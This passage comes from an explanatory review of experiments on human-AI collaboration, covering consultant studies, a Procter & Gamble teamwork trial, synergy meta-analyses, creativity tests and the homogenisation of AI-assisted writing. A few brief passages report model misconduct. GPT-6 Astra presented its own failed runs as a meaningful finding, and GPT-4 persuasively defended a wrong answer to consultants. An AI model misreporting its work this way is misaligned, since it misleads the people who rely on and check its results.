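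Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, considers the study dated because it used the 2023 version of GPT-4. He also doubts that the case has a correct answer, and says a business student might defend an analysis to a professor in much the same way. His doubt about the answer is hard to reconcile with the 84.5% of unaided consultants who reached it. He is right that the model's replies resemble how people justify a conclusion when asked. The same replies would be unobjectionable if the conclusion were true, so they are hard to use as a sign that it is false.

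The study has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of hearing the same answer again. It also gives little support to the verdict of Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". About 65% of the consultants with GPT-4 chose the right brand although a plain prompt produced the wrong one, so most of them overruled the model or reached the answer another way. But 65% is well below 84.5%, and the difference matters to a firm that relies on human review.

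The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and having separate AI systems criticise the output. The centaur who asked for a formula and then did the calculation in Excel was already following the first recommendation, because the model could not generate arguments against the result there.

### What the consultants learned

Candelon and colleagues regard the effects on skill as perhaps their most important result. They say that centaurs deepened their knowledge of the business problem ("upskilling"), cyborgs learned how to work with AI ("newskilling"), and self-automators did neither. They therefore warn that firms may be losing the expertise they depend on.

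Accounts of the study differ on what happened to the cyborgs' professional expertise. Candelon and colleagues write that the cyborgs maintained it by staying involved, while Walsh reports that they gained little. Both can be true, since the cyborgs could have kept their expertise without adding much to it.

All these claims are based on recorded chats and follow-up interviews. Neither account reports a later test in which the consultants worked on a new case without the model, so we can't tell whether a centaur who looked up the formula for a growth rate still knew it a month later. Consultants with GPT-4 also spent only about half an hour on the brand case, and hardly anyone gains or loses much professional expertise in that time. The researchers could see only whether people had an opportunity to learn, and a self-automator who pastes everything into one prompt has very little. It is reasonable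 to predict that years of working this way would leave someone less skilled, especially a junior employee who never learned to do the analysis, but the experiment did not test this.

A firm could measure the effect by randomly assigning new staff to different ways of working for several months and then testing everyone without AI. It would also need to keep people from going back to the way of working they prefer.

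### A model in place of a colleague

The consultants worked alone, whereas companies often develop products in teams. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can do some of what a human teammate does. They held one-day online workshops at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024, where 791 employees worked on real problems from their own business units. Those with the best proposals could present them to their unit's leaders.

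The experiment randomly assigned employees to work alone or in a pair, with or without AI. The model was GPT-4, except in the July workshop, which used GPT-4o. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. They were usually strangers and worked together by video call. Several expert evaluators rated each proposal without knowing who had produced it or how.

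| Group | Proposals | Quality compared with one person alone | Average length | Rated in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | – | 381 words | 5.8% |
| Two people | 115 | +0.24 | 412 words | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 886 words | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 925 words | 15.0% |

The quality column is in standard deviations, which measure how widely the scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 moves an average proposal above about 64% of those from people who worked alone without AI.

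One person with the model did about as well as two people without it. Once a person had the model, adding a colleague made almost no difference to average quality. Pairs with the model produced the largest share of top-rated proposals, but their lead over pairs without it could well be due to chance.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues use these figures to estimate how much of the model's help replaces a colleague. The model added 0.37 for people working alone but only 0.15 for pairs (0.39 − 0.24). They treat the 0.15, about 40% of the solo gain, as help that is useful to anyone, and attribute the remaining 60% to help a teammate would otherwise have provided. They call the split indicative, but it is less certain than that, because the experiment can't distinguish the 0.15 gain from zero. The smaller gain for pairs would also appear if good proposals were harder to improve than mediocre ones.

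Proposals written with AI were more than twice as long, so the evaluators may have rewarded length. The researchers found no link between length and quality among proposals written without AI, but few of those can have been anywhere near 900 words, so this only partly rules out an effect of length. At an earlier stage, everyone listed five short ideas before choosing one to develop. The ideas from people with AI were already better on average, which is better evidence that length doesn't explain the difference.

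However, people with AI were worse at choosing among their ideas. They picked the best of the five about 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI. People with AI still chose better ideas, because they had better ones to choose from. The researchers suggest that the model's approval may have weakened people's judgement, or that people know ideas less well when they didn't work them out themselves. The approval didn't make them overconfident about the final result, though. They were nine percentage points less likely than people working alone without AI to expect a place in the top tenth.

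When working alone without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose marketing ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI. Employees who rarely worked on new products benefited from using AI (+0.32), while pairing them with a colleague, without giving either of them AI, hardly helped (+0.02).

Dell'Acqua and colleagues interpret this as AI helping people think beyond their own departments. Their records of how people used the model allow another interpretation. For many participants, more than three quarters of the sentences in their final proposals came almost word for word from the model's output. If an engineer and a marketer both submit mainly GPT-4's text, their proposals will show the same balance between technical and commercial ideas, however each of them thinks. This may not matter to a company if the proposals are good.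 But a human colleague from another department also brings knowledge the model lacks, such as why the last attempt failed, and a one-day exercise gives little opportunity for that knowledge to matter.

The employees enjoyed working with the model. Positive feelings such as enthusiasm rose by 0.46 standard deviations more among people working alone with AI than among people working alone without it. For human pairs without AI, the difference from that same group was 0.27. Anxiety and frustration also fell among those with AI. The participants had signed up for a programme to learn about generative AI, so some of those who worked without it may have been disappointed. A pleasant first day with a new tool is also weak evidence of what a year without a human teammate would be like. The researchers point out that some friction between colleagues is useful because disagreement can lead to better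 ideas.

Procter & Gamble gave money to the Harvard institute behind the research, and one of the researchers had previously consulted for the company, though the team says it kept full independence. For a firm thinking of replacing colleagues with software, the choice of comparison is a bigger weakness than these ties. Each human team was two strangers on a video call, which is a modest standard for teamwork, and a pair who had worked together for years might have been harder to match.

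The models in these workplaces dated from 2023 and 2024. A current model would probably get the brand case right, but a model that does a job better isn't necessarily better at helping someone else do it. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) separately measures how well a model carries out a work task and how well it guides a worker who carries it out. The model that ranked first at doing the tasks was a worse guide than another model on five of the seven. On average, only one model's guidance led to better results than no guidance, and on three tasks the unaided worker ranked above every assisted one.

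## Experiments that grade joint work against people alone and AI alone

In an experiment at Procter & Gamble, employees who had GPT-4 wrote better proposals than employees who worked alone without it. The experiment can't show whether those employees improved on GPT-4, because none of its four groups tested the model by itself. If GPT-4 could have written equally good proposals from the same brief, the employees added nothing. To settle this, researchers would need to score the person alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same task.

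### Augmentation and synergy

These experiments compare the person's score alone (H), the machine's score alone (M), and the score they reach together (T). Augmentation is T − H, the gain over the person alone. Synergy is T − max(H, M), the gain over whichever of them does better alone.

augmentation = T − H

synergy = T − max(H, M)

Suppose a person scores 60 on a task, an AI scores 75, and together they score 70. Augmentation is 70 − 60 = +10 and synergy is 70 − 75 = −5. The person does better with the AI than without it, but the AI alone gets the best result.

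When the AI alone outscores the person alone, synergy equals augmentation minus the AI's lead over the person (10 − 15 = −5). A new model can therefore raise the joint score and lower synergy at the same time. If the next release scores 90 alone and raises the joint score to 80, augmentation doubles to +20 and synergy falls to −10.

### What 106 older experiments found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled experiments that reported scores for people alone, AI alone, and the two together. Their search found 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Of these, 74 qualified, containing 106 experiments with 370 results.

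Some experiments measured accuracy and others errors or quality, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. Average augmentation was 0.64, which on a bell curve puts the typical person with AI above about 74% of people without it. Average synergy was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), meaning that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

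Synergy averaged −0.27 when participants chose from a fixed set of options and +0.19 when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 results came from creation tasks, too few to distinguish +0.19 from zero, but the difference between the two averages was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines a part that needs human insight with a lot of routine filling-in that a machine can take over. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then chose the final answer.

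Who was better to begin with mattered even more. One set of experiments shows this neatly because the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy stayed the same while the task changed:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

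The same pattern held across the whole collection. Synergy averaged +0.46 where people were better than the AI and −0.54 where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while others can't tell its good advice from its bad. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and part of the pattern is arithmetic. Where the AI was better, augmentation was 0.74, but the AI's lead over people alone was larger than that.

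Two popular remedies, explaining the AI's advice to people and showing them how confident the AI was, made no measurable difference on average. Dividing the task in advance, so that each side does only the part it is better at, is closer to what a centaur does. Only three of the experiments tried this, and their average synergy was +0.22, with an interval (−0.42 to 0.87) too wide to show whether the true average is positive or negative.

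The augmentation figure is probably too high, because the researchers found signs that experiments in which AI helped people were more likely to be published and did not correct for this. They found no such signs for synergy. The results also varied enormously, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular job.

These results are best read as history, because ChatGPT had been public for only seven months when the search period ended, and few of the experiments can have involved anything like a current assistant model. About 85% of the results concerned choosing among options, usually with software that recommended an answer and a person who accepted or rejected it. We can therefore infer little from the negative average about writing a story with a 2026 model. The finding about relative strength is more likely to last, because it concerns the gap between the person and the machine rather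 than a particular system. If it does, synergy should be harder to achieve now, because machines have improved a great deal relative to people since 2023.

### A human partner or an AI partner

Lai, Luchini, Beaty and Lauharatanahirun instead compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each worked with an AI chatbot. In an interview with McAuliffe (2026), in *Q&A*, Lai argues that an AI that talks back is best compared with another person who talks back. The team assigned partners and the first turn at random, and partners took turns so that they would contribute about equally.

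One task was to think of unusual uses for a common object such as a brick or a fork, a standard creativity test, and the other was to write a story. On the first task, human pairs came up with about 10 uses per object, while people working with the chatbot came up with about 12. The chatbot's ideas were also longer, at about 13 words compared with three.

The AI partnerships also seemed more original at first, but Beaty told McAuliffe that this advantage disappeared once the team accounted for length, which leaves something like a draw on originality. The correction is fair when the extra words add nothing to the idea, as when "doorstop" becomes "a sturdy and versatile doorstop for your home". But it may remove deserved credit from an answer like "a doorstop you heat in the oven to warm the hall", where the extra words contain the idea.

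The stronger result in favour of human pairs is variety. Their ideas were further apart in meaning than those of people working with the chatbot, and the gap between their ideas grew more as the session went on. Some of this is unsurprising, because two people have two sets of memories to draw on. But when the researchers counted only each participant's own ideas, they still found more variety with a human partner. Lai tentatively suggests that participants were less engaged when working with the AI. Participants may also have been responding to whatever came just before. If so, a partner with a narrow range of ideas would narrow theirs.

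The experiment doesn't measure augmentation or synergy, because it compared one person working with AI to a pair of people. The pair also had two people's time to work with. A manager with two employees might reasonably give each a chatbot, and the fair comparison would then be between a human pair and the combined ideas of two people who each worked with AI.

### Pairs of GPT-4 agents against pairs of people

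Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks*, tested AI teams with no human members. The study used three problems: improving the food in a staff cafeteria, dealing with disruptive employee parties, and finding ways for society to save water. Each answer had to be 50 to 100 words long. Three trained evaluators rated the 1,212 ideas for creativity, novelty and usefulness.

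The human answers came from 102 pairs recruited through a British university in December 2023. They worked in an online chatroom during a 40-minute session that paid £7. GPT-4 produced the AI answers in three arrangements.

In one arrangement, one copy of the model, the generator, proposed an idea. Another copy, the evaluator, scored the idea's creativity out of 10 and explained how to improve it. The generator then revised the idea, and the exchange continued until the evaluator gave it a 10, which took about four rounds. The researchers made the generator's word choice more random and the evaluator's as little random as possible. In another arrangement, the two copies took turns criticising and rewriting the idea. In the last, a single copy answered once.

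Both kinds of AI pair beat the human pairs on creativity and novelty in all three problems. A single copy was more creative than the human pairs on the cafeteria and parties problems, but not on saving water. On the parties problem, only the single copy produced measurably more useful ideas than the human pairs. On saving water, the generator-and-evaluator pair produced the most useful ideas.

Luan and colleagues attribute the success of the AI pairs to the exchange between agents, but their design can't separate the effect of exchange from the effect of revision. Both agents were the same model, and the single copy was never allowed a second draft. The natural control would have been a single copy told to criticise and rewrite its own answer four times, which might have done equally well. The experiment also had no people working alone, although the researchers themselves point out that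 people in groups often do worse than the same people working separately.

The experiment also had no human-AI condition. When an odd number of people turned up for a session, the person left over worked with a chatbot, and the researchers discarded the data. They base their claim that people are no more creative with AI than without it on earlier work, including the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which they misread. The meta-analysis found that people with AI did clearly better than people alone, and fell short only when compared with whichever did better, people alone or AI alone. It found no such shortfall for creative tasks.

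Luan and colleagues claim that a single AI system is no more creative than people, citing a 2025 meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer, *Has AI Surpassed Humans in Creative Idea Generation?* The meta-analysis compares people alone with AI alone, so it does not show what they can do together.

### How both results can hold

Human pairs did better than people working with a chatbot at Penn State, but worse than pairs of GPT-4 agents in Britain. These results are compatible because adding a person to an AI can make performance worse, as it did in many cases in the older experiments.

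The tasks also rewarded different things. A three-word use for a brick consists only of an idea, while a 75-word plan for saving water also has to be developed and explained, and language models fill in that kind of detail easily.

The studies differ most in how they scored ideas. Luan's evaluators rated each idea separately, while the main Penn State result concerned how much the ideas in a set differed from one another. Suppose a library wants to attract visitors and collects five ideas from human pairs and five from an AI system. The human ideas include a seed exchange, a repair evening and a karaoke night, and evaluators score the five at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9. The AI's ideas are all well-planned evening events and score 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8. The AI has the higher average, 7.4 to 5.4, but the human ideas are more varied. They also include the best single idea, though that only helps if the librarian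 can recognise it.

The scores are invented to show that either list can count as "more creative", depending on the measure. Neither experiment shows that the best human idea beats the best AI idea. Variety matters more in brainstorming, which is supposed to produce a wide range of options to choose from later. A company that will use the first answer it gets should care about the average.

### What a person adds to a stronger model

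The simplest job for a person working with a strong model is to check its answers. Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of the model's wrong answers and spoils 4% of its right ones by overruling them. If the model gets 75 answers in 100 right, the reviewer fixes 10 and spoils 3, and the total rises to 82. If a new model gets 95 right, the same reviewer fixes 2 and spoils nearly 4, and the total falls to about 93.

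In general, let *m* be the share of answers the model gets right, *c* the share of wrong answers the reviewer corrects, and *b* the share of right answers the reviewer spoils. Then the reviewer helps only if

(1 − *m*) × *c* > *m* × *b*

This reviewer breaks even with a model that is right about 91% of the time. With a more accurate model, the reviewer has to overrule it more selectively or stop overruling it. A sensible reviewer would overrule a better model less often, which lowers *b*. But *c* may fall too, because the errors that remain may be harder to catch. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) finds that Anthropic's newest public model still falls well behind people in places, but no longer because of simple errors or invented facts. The remaining weaknesses are harder to describe, and presumably harder for a reviewer to notice.

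The inequality counts every mistake equally, which is often wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of radiology, where a rare error can do far more harm than the others. A doctor who slightly lowers average accuracy but catches the occasional missed tumour is worth keeping, even if the synergy score is negative.

It also assumes that answers are simply right or wrong. Much paid work isn't like that, and the best models of late 2026 still leave plenty to improve in it. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. That figure overstates how much of the work was done, because the models tended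 to meet the easier requirements. If an employee had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

One of the failures shows what a person could contribute. GPT-6 Astra ran a small pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. A colleague who asked why so many answers were blank would have saved the study, even without any expertise beyond the model's.

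*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that six models, including these two newer ones, still fell short of Epoch's standard on every task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference suggests that people are still useful for choosing, though the Procter & Gamble employees with AI were not good at it either.

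Models also did poorly on other tests of judgement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had models design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

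Freelance work shows how quickly the gap between AI alone and people alone can change. The Remote Labor Index compares an AI agent's work on real commissions, from architecture to animation, with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5's work was at least as good as the professional's on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index appeared in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The professional still did better on most projects, and on those, the older experiments suggest that a professional working with the AI would do better than either alone. The index didn't test this, because no professional worked on the projects with the AI.

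A person working with a model can also save time without producing better work. A flawed draft is useful if checking and repairing it takes less time than doing the work from scratch. A cluttered chart is quick to fix, but a pilot experiment that someone has to run again may not save any time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a trial of a method for measuring such gains. Participants were randomly assigned to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This shows that a better model made the joint work faster, but not how much of the progress still depended on the person.

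Once a model's first attempt is usually good enough, checking can take more time than it saves. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from Epoch's tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work.

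## Experiments on how alike the results become

Homogenisation is the tendency of AI-assisted work by different people to become more alike. Researchers can detect it only by comparing the works with one another, because scoring proposals one at a time would not reveal that forty of them make the same suggestion. It can happen even when each work improves.

### Measuring similarity

Researchers usually turn each text into an embedding, calculate the similarity of every pair, and take the mean. The standard formula for a pair is cosine similarity:

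cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

For the numerator, each number in one embedding is multiplied by the matching number in the other, and the products are added up. The denominator is the product of the two embeddings' lengths. The result is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, and it falls as they point further apart.

Suppose three residents write to the newspaper about opening the library on Sundays. A real embedding of each letter would have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Letter A, about people with weekday jobs, has the embedding (3, 4). Letter B, about families, has (4, 3). Letter C, about the cost of heating an empty building, has (5, 0). All three have length 5, so the similarity of A and B is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 25 = 0.96. If C's writer had used an assistant that added a paragraph about families, the letter's embedding might have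 been (4.8, 1.4) instead.

| Pair | C written alone | C written with AI |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| A and C | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| B and C | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Mean | 0.79 | 0.90 |

The homogenisation is the rise in similarity from 0.79 to 0.90. Neither figure means much by itself, because the scale depends on the embedding model. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) compared random pairs of comments from two political forums on Reddit and found a mean similarity of 0.92 with one embedding model, 0.52 with another and 0.11 with a third.

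Length also distorts the measure. When Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 comments to their first 10 words and then to their first 150, the longer versions scored as more alike (0.968 against 0.904 on the first model). Liu had earlier concluded that conservative users' comments grew more alike after ChatGPT appeared, while liberal users' comments changed far less. Length alone reproduced about four-fifths of that contrast. The conservative comments had been getting shorter until 2022 and then stopped, and Liu had mistaken the end of the decline for an effect of AI.

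Experiments that randomise access to the model and hold everyone to the same word count are much less prone to this problem. But embeddings still mix a text's topic with its style, so many researchers also count shared words and phrases. Neither measure shows whether readers see the writers as more alike.

### Early experiments

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people in Britain write an eight-sentence adventure story for young readers. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Those with access to GPT-4 couldn't paste its ideas into their stories or change the request sent to the model.

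About 600 other people rated the stories. Stories from the five-idea group scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (roughly, how publishable the story was) than stories by people writing alone. Writers who had done poorly on a short test of verbal creativity gained most, and those who had done best gained almost nothing.

The stories written with access to ideas were also more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with up to five. These increases are roughly a tenth of the range among stories written alone, whose scores spanned only about 8 points. The stories written with access to ideas were also closer to GPT-4's ideas, which suggests that the added similarity came from those ideas. Raters judged each story more novel because they each read only six stories rather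 than all of them.

Liu and Shu measured these stories again with three embedding models and found the same effect with each. The effect reversed, however, after a common correction that subtracts the average embedding, to remove what all the texts share, and then rescales what remains to a standard length. The AI-assisted stories lay closer to the average, so little remained of them after the subtraction, and the rescaling magnified small accidental differences until those stories looked more varied than the others. When Liu and Shu left out the rescaling, the original effect came back, so the finding is sound.

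In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) tested a tool that supplied text, not just ideas as in Doshi and Hauser's experiment. Thirty-eight experienced freelance writers wrote 300 short essays between March and July 2023 on topics such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with the base model GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI had further trained on human feedback. Some writers did more than one session. When working with a model, writers could press the tab key to see five possible continuations.

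In Padmakumar and He's experiment, writers used GPT-3 and InstructGPT about equally. They accepted a suggestion for roughly 70% of their requests, and about a third of each finished essay came from the model. But only InstructGPT made the essays measurably more alike. Padmakumar and He reduced each essay to its main points and scored how much the wording of those points overlapped between essays. The mean score was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT.

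They then separated the text by who had written it. Writers' own phrases and arguments were no more repetitive with InstructGPT than with GPT-3. The additional similarity came from the passages InstructGPT supplied, and the five continuations it offered at any one point were already more alike than GPT-3's. This supports the preference for base models in "Cyborgism", but GPT-3 may still have had a small effect. Similarity among its essays rose about a third as much as with InstructGPT, which could be chance or a real effect too small to detect with 100 essays per group.

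Texts can also become alike by moving toward one group's way of writing. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and to email their boss asking for leave. Some received inline suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. The model most often suggested pizza or sushi for the food, and it suggested Christmas for the festival.

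The model's suggestions made Indian participants write more like Americans. They changed what the Indian participants wrote about and how they wrote about it, and some described their own food and festivals as an outsider would. Indians also took more of their text from the model than Americans did (53% against 42%) and altered its suggestions in slightly more of their essays. Both groups finished about a third faster with the suggestions, but each accepted suggestion sped up the Indian writers less.

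Agarwal and colleagues had not told the model to favour Western examples, and in a trial run it switched to Indian ones once the text contained an Indian reference. A person who had typed "My favourite festival is Diwali because" would have received more fitting suggestions than one who paused after "My favourite festival is". The Western default matters most to people who haven't yet decided what to write, and it disadvantages Americans very little.

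### From the first draft to the submission

None of these writers could ask the model for something different, and none earned more for standing out. Jo and Raghavan changed both conditions in their experiments with 200 short stories and 400 camera pitches. Half the writers could use GPT-5 mini however they liked. Stories had to be 250–350 words and pitches 100–125, which limits how much differences in length could distort the comparison.

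The researchers told half of the writers in each group that they were in a competition with thousands of entries and that only the most original would earn a bonus. They told the other half that everyone who met a standard of technical quality would earn one. The standard was clear organisation and correct grammar for stories, and accurate, complete and clearly presented information for pitches. The two rewards therefore differed in how scarce they were as well as in what they were for. The researchers eventually gave everybody the same small bonus, so any effect of the rewards came from what people expected.

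The model's first complete drafts closely resembled one another. Many stories opened with "I woke up in" or with a narrator giving their name and temperament. The table shows how much greater the similarity was among the drafts and among the submissions than among texts by people who wrote alone for the same reward. The figures come from one widely used embedding model.

| Task and reward | First AI draft | Submitted text | Excess similarity left |
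|---|---|---|---|
| Story, originality | +0.221 | +0.043 | 20% |
| Story, technical quality | +0.196 | +0.062 | 32% |
| Pitch, originality | +0.157 | +0.030 | 19% |
| Pitch, technical quality | +0.173 | +0.117 | 68% |

In three of the four groups, most of the excess similarity had disappeared by the time people submitted their work. The percentages are rough, with margins of about plus or minus 20 points, but other embedding models mostly gave similar results. An experiment that measured only the model's output would have greatly overstated the effect on what people submit.

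Editing is only part of the explanation. Some AI users never asked for a draft, so their texts count among the submissions but not among the drafts. Others asked for one and then used almost none of it. Jo and Raghavan measured how much of each submission came word for word from the model, leaving out phrases the writer had typed first. Most people kept either a great deal of the model's text or very little. Stories by those who kept little were generally no more alike than stories by people without AI, even though these writers had sent the assistant almost three requests on average.

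By the time they were submitted, the AI-assisted stories shared no more wording with one another than unaided stories did, but by most embedding measures they were still more similar to one another for at least one of the two rewards. The writers had changed the words more thoroughly than the plot or the way it was told. Some shared wording remained in the pitches, as might be expected when everyone had 125 words to describe the same camera.

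### What rewards for originality changed

Promising a bonus for originality made the pitches of people using AI more varied on six of the seven embedding measures. On the measure used in the table, the bonus removed about 74% (±35 percentage points) of the extra similarity that AI produced when people were rewarded for quality. For stories, the figure was 30% (±85 points), which is consistent with either a large benefit or none. The story experiment had half as many writers, and their free choice of plot may also have left less room for a reward to increase variety.

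Even with the reward, the AI-assisted pitches were still significantly more alike than the unaided ones on four of the seven measures. Across both tasks and both rewards, AI-assisted work was more alike than unaided work in 19 of 28 comparisons.

In the pitch experiment, the reward for technical quality may have made the pitches more alike, while the reward for originality did little. The grading scheme for quality asked for complete product information, which gave everyone a reason to mention the same zoom, battery life and colours. But unaided writers rewarded for quality worked under the same scheme, and on the measure in the table, their pitches were no more alike than those of unaided writers rewarded for originality, though some other measures did find a difference. The scheme probably explains part of the gap, and the rest seems to come from combining it with a model that readily turns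 a list of features into a standard advertisement.

People seeking originality achieved it mostly through their own writing. In the pitch experiment, they put hardly more effort into their requests than the others, but they kept less of the model's text. For the typical AI user, 67% of the pitch was traceable to the model under the originality reward, compared with 87% under the quality reward. In the story experiment, people rewarded for originality spent up to 50% longer composing requests, with no matching gain in variety. Changing the model's text seems to work better than asking the model to be more original.

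Jo and Raghavan found that rewarding originality somewhat lowered technical quality. They had a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, grade every text on the schemes the quality group had seen. On 40 stories that a person also graded, the model's total was within one point of the person's 97.5% of the time, on a scale from 2 to 8. Sloppier writing doesn't fully explain the greater variety, because among pitches with the same score, those written for originality were still more varied, as were stories at the two most common scores. Grading organisation and grammar can also penalise a story for being unusual, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that readers would like it less.

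Story writers who kept more of the model's text reported more experience of writing with AI, averaging 1.84 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.26 for those who kept less. Experienced users sent more requests and asked for more partial edits, but their requests were not noticeably more sophisticated. The obvious explanation is that people who like what these models write use them more often. Still, the finding doesn't support the hope that homogenisation will fade as people get used to the tools.

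### The model, the interface or the incentive

Padmakumar and He found that people produced more varied work when GPT-3, whose output is more varied, replaced InstructGPT and nothing else changed, as would be expected if the model itself makes people's work more alike. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, asked people and a newer model, Alibaba's Qwen3, why the stars might be disappearing one by one. People suggested a passing cloud, aliens draining the stars' energy, and an artist erasing an illusion. The three sample answers from Qwen3 were narrower, all involving dark matter or something like it drifting or moving across the galaxy.

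But a model's output also depends on the prompt. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) compared human fiction with AI fiction written from elaborate prompts. Within each genre, the AI texts were less alike than the human ones. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment with 300 story plots generated through ten different AI characters. It suggests that the loss of variety may come from giving everyone the same set-up, not from an inherent limit of the model. Doshi and Hauser had sent GPT-4 the same one-line request for every writer on a given topic. The model can produce more varied work than it does by default, but most people in these experiments saw only its default output.

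If the interface explains homogenisation, the same model should make work more or less alike depending on which parts the person does. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, tested this with 285 students and ChatGPT 3.5, an old model by the time the study appeared. The students wrote a 1,000-word story alone on one day and another with AI the next. For the second story, the researchers randomly assigned how each student and the model divided the work. The stories' mean similarity was 0.779 when the model produced the idea, outline, draft and edits and the student only approved or rejected them. It was 0.743 when student and model worked together throughout, and 0.710 when the student wrote the outline and the model then drafted from it. Stories written alone scored 0.647.

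How alike the stories are therefore depends partly on who has the idea. The students who did their own planning produced more varied stories in about the same time as the other groups. The approve-or-reject arrangement was stricter than most real use because Hosanagar and Ahn forbade those students to offer any ideas, so its result mainly shows how alike ChatGPT's own stories were. The outline group is more informative because its stories had human plots. They were still much more alike than stories written alone, so drafting with ChatGPT also seems to make stories more similar. However, the comparison with unaided stories is weaker than the comparison among the three groups, since everyone wrote without AI first.

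The differences between the early experiments also fit this explanation. A tool that offers a story idea affects the plot, and one that completes sentences can supply arguments or narrow a writer's topics. A chat window lets writers do almost anything, including ignore the draft. Jo and Raghavan think this freedom is why their writers recovered so much variety. That is plausible, but they didn't randomise the interface, and in the story experiment their writers had made a plan before the assistant appeared.

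On the third explanation, homogenisation is largely a choice, because people keep the standard draft when it is good enough and they gain nothing by changing it. Homogenisation should then be strong in routine reports and weaker in university applications, even with the same model and the same chat window. The pitch experiment is direct evidence for this, since only the promised reward differed. A bonus of a dollar or two is a much weaker incentive than a university place, and a stronger one might restore more variety. It might not if people can't tell what is standard about their draft because they never see anyone else's.

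These explanations can all be true. The model determines how alike the drafts are, the interface affects how much of a draft can reach the final text, and the reward affects how much of it the writer replaces. Researchers would have to vary all three in the same experiment to find out how much each contributes. Padmakumar and He varied the model, Hosanagar and Ahn varied the division of work, and Jo and Raghavan varied the reward.

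Nguyen and colleagues studied the related question of what happens as more people adopt the same model. Human raters gave the highest average quality scores to answers copied straight from Qwen3. Copying also took the least effort, but it caused the steepest loss of variety. More variety survived when a person revised the model's draft or the model finished a person's draft, though still less than among people working alone. People who care only about the quality of their own answers therefore have good reason to copy, while the loss of variety is spread over everyone. Doshi and Hauser had earlier called this a social dilemma.

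The loss doesn't grow evenly. Let *x* be the share of people who use the model, and measure variety as the average difference between two works picked at random. Both works come from people without AI with probability (1 − *x*)², both come from AI users with probability *x*², and otherwise there is one of each. So

variety = (1 − *x*)² × *P* + 2*x*(1 − *x*) × *B* + *x*² × *A*

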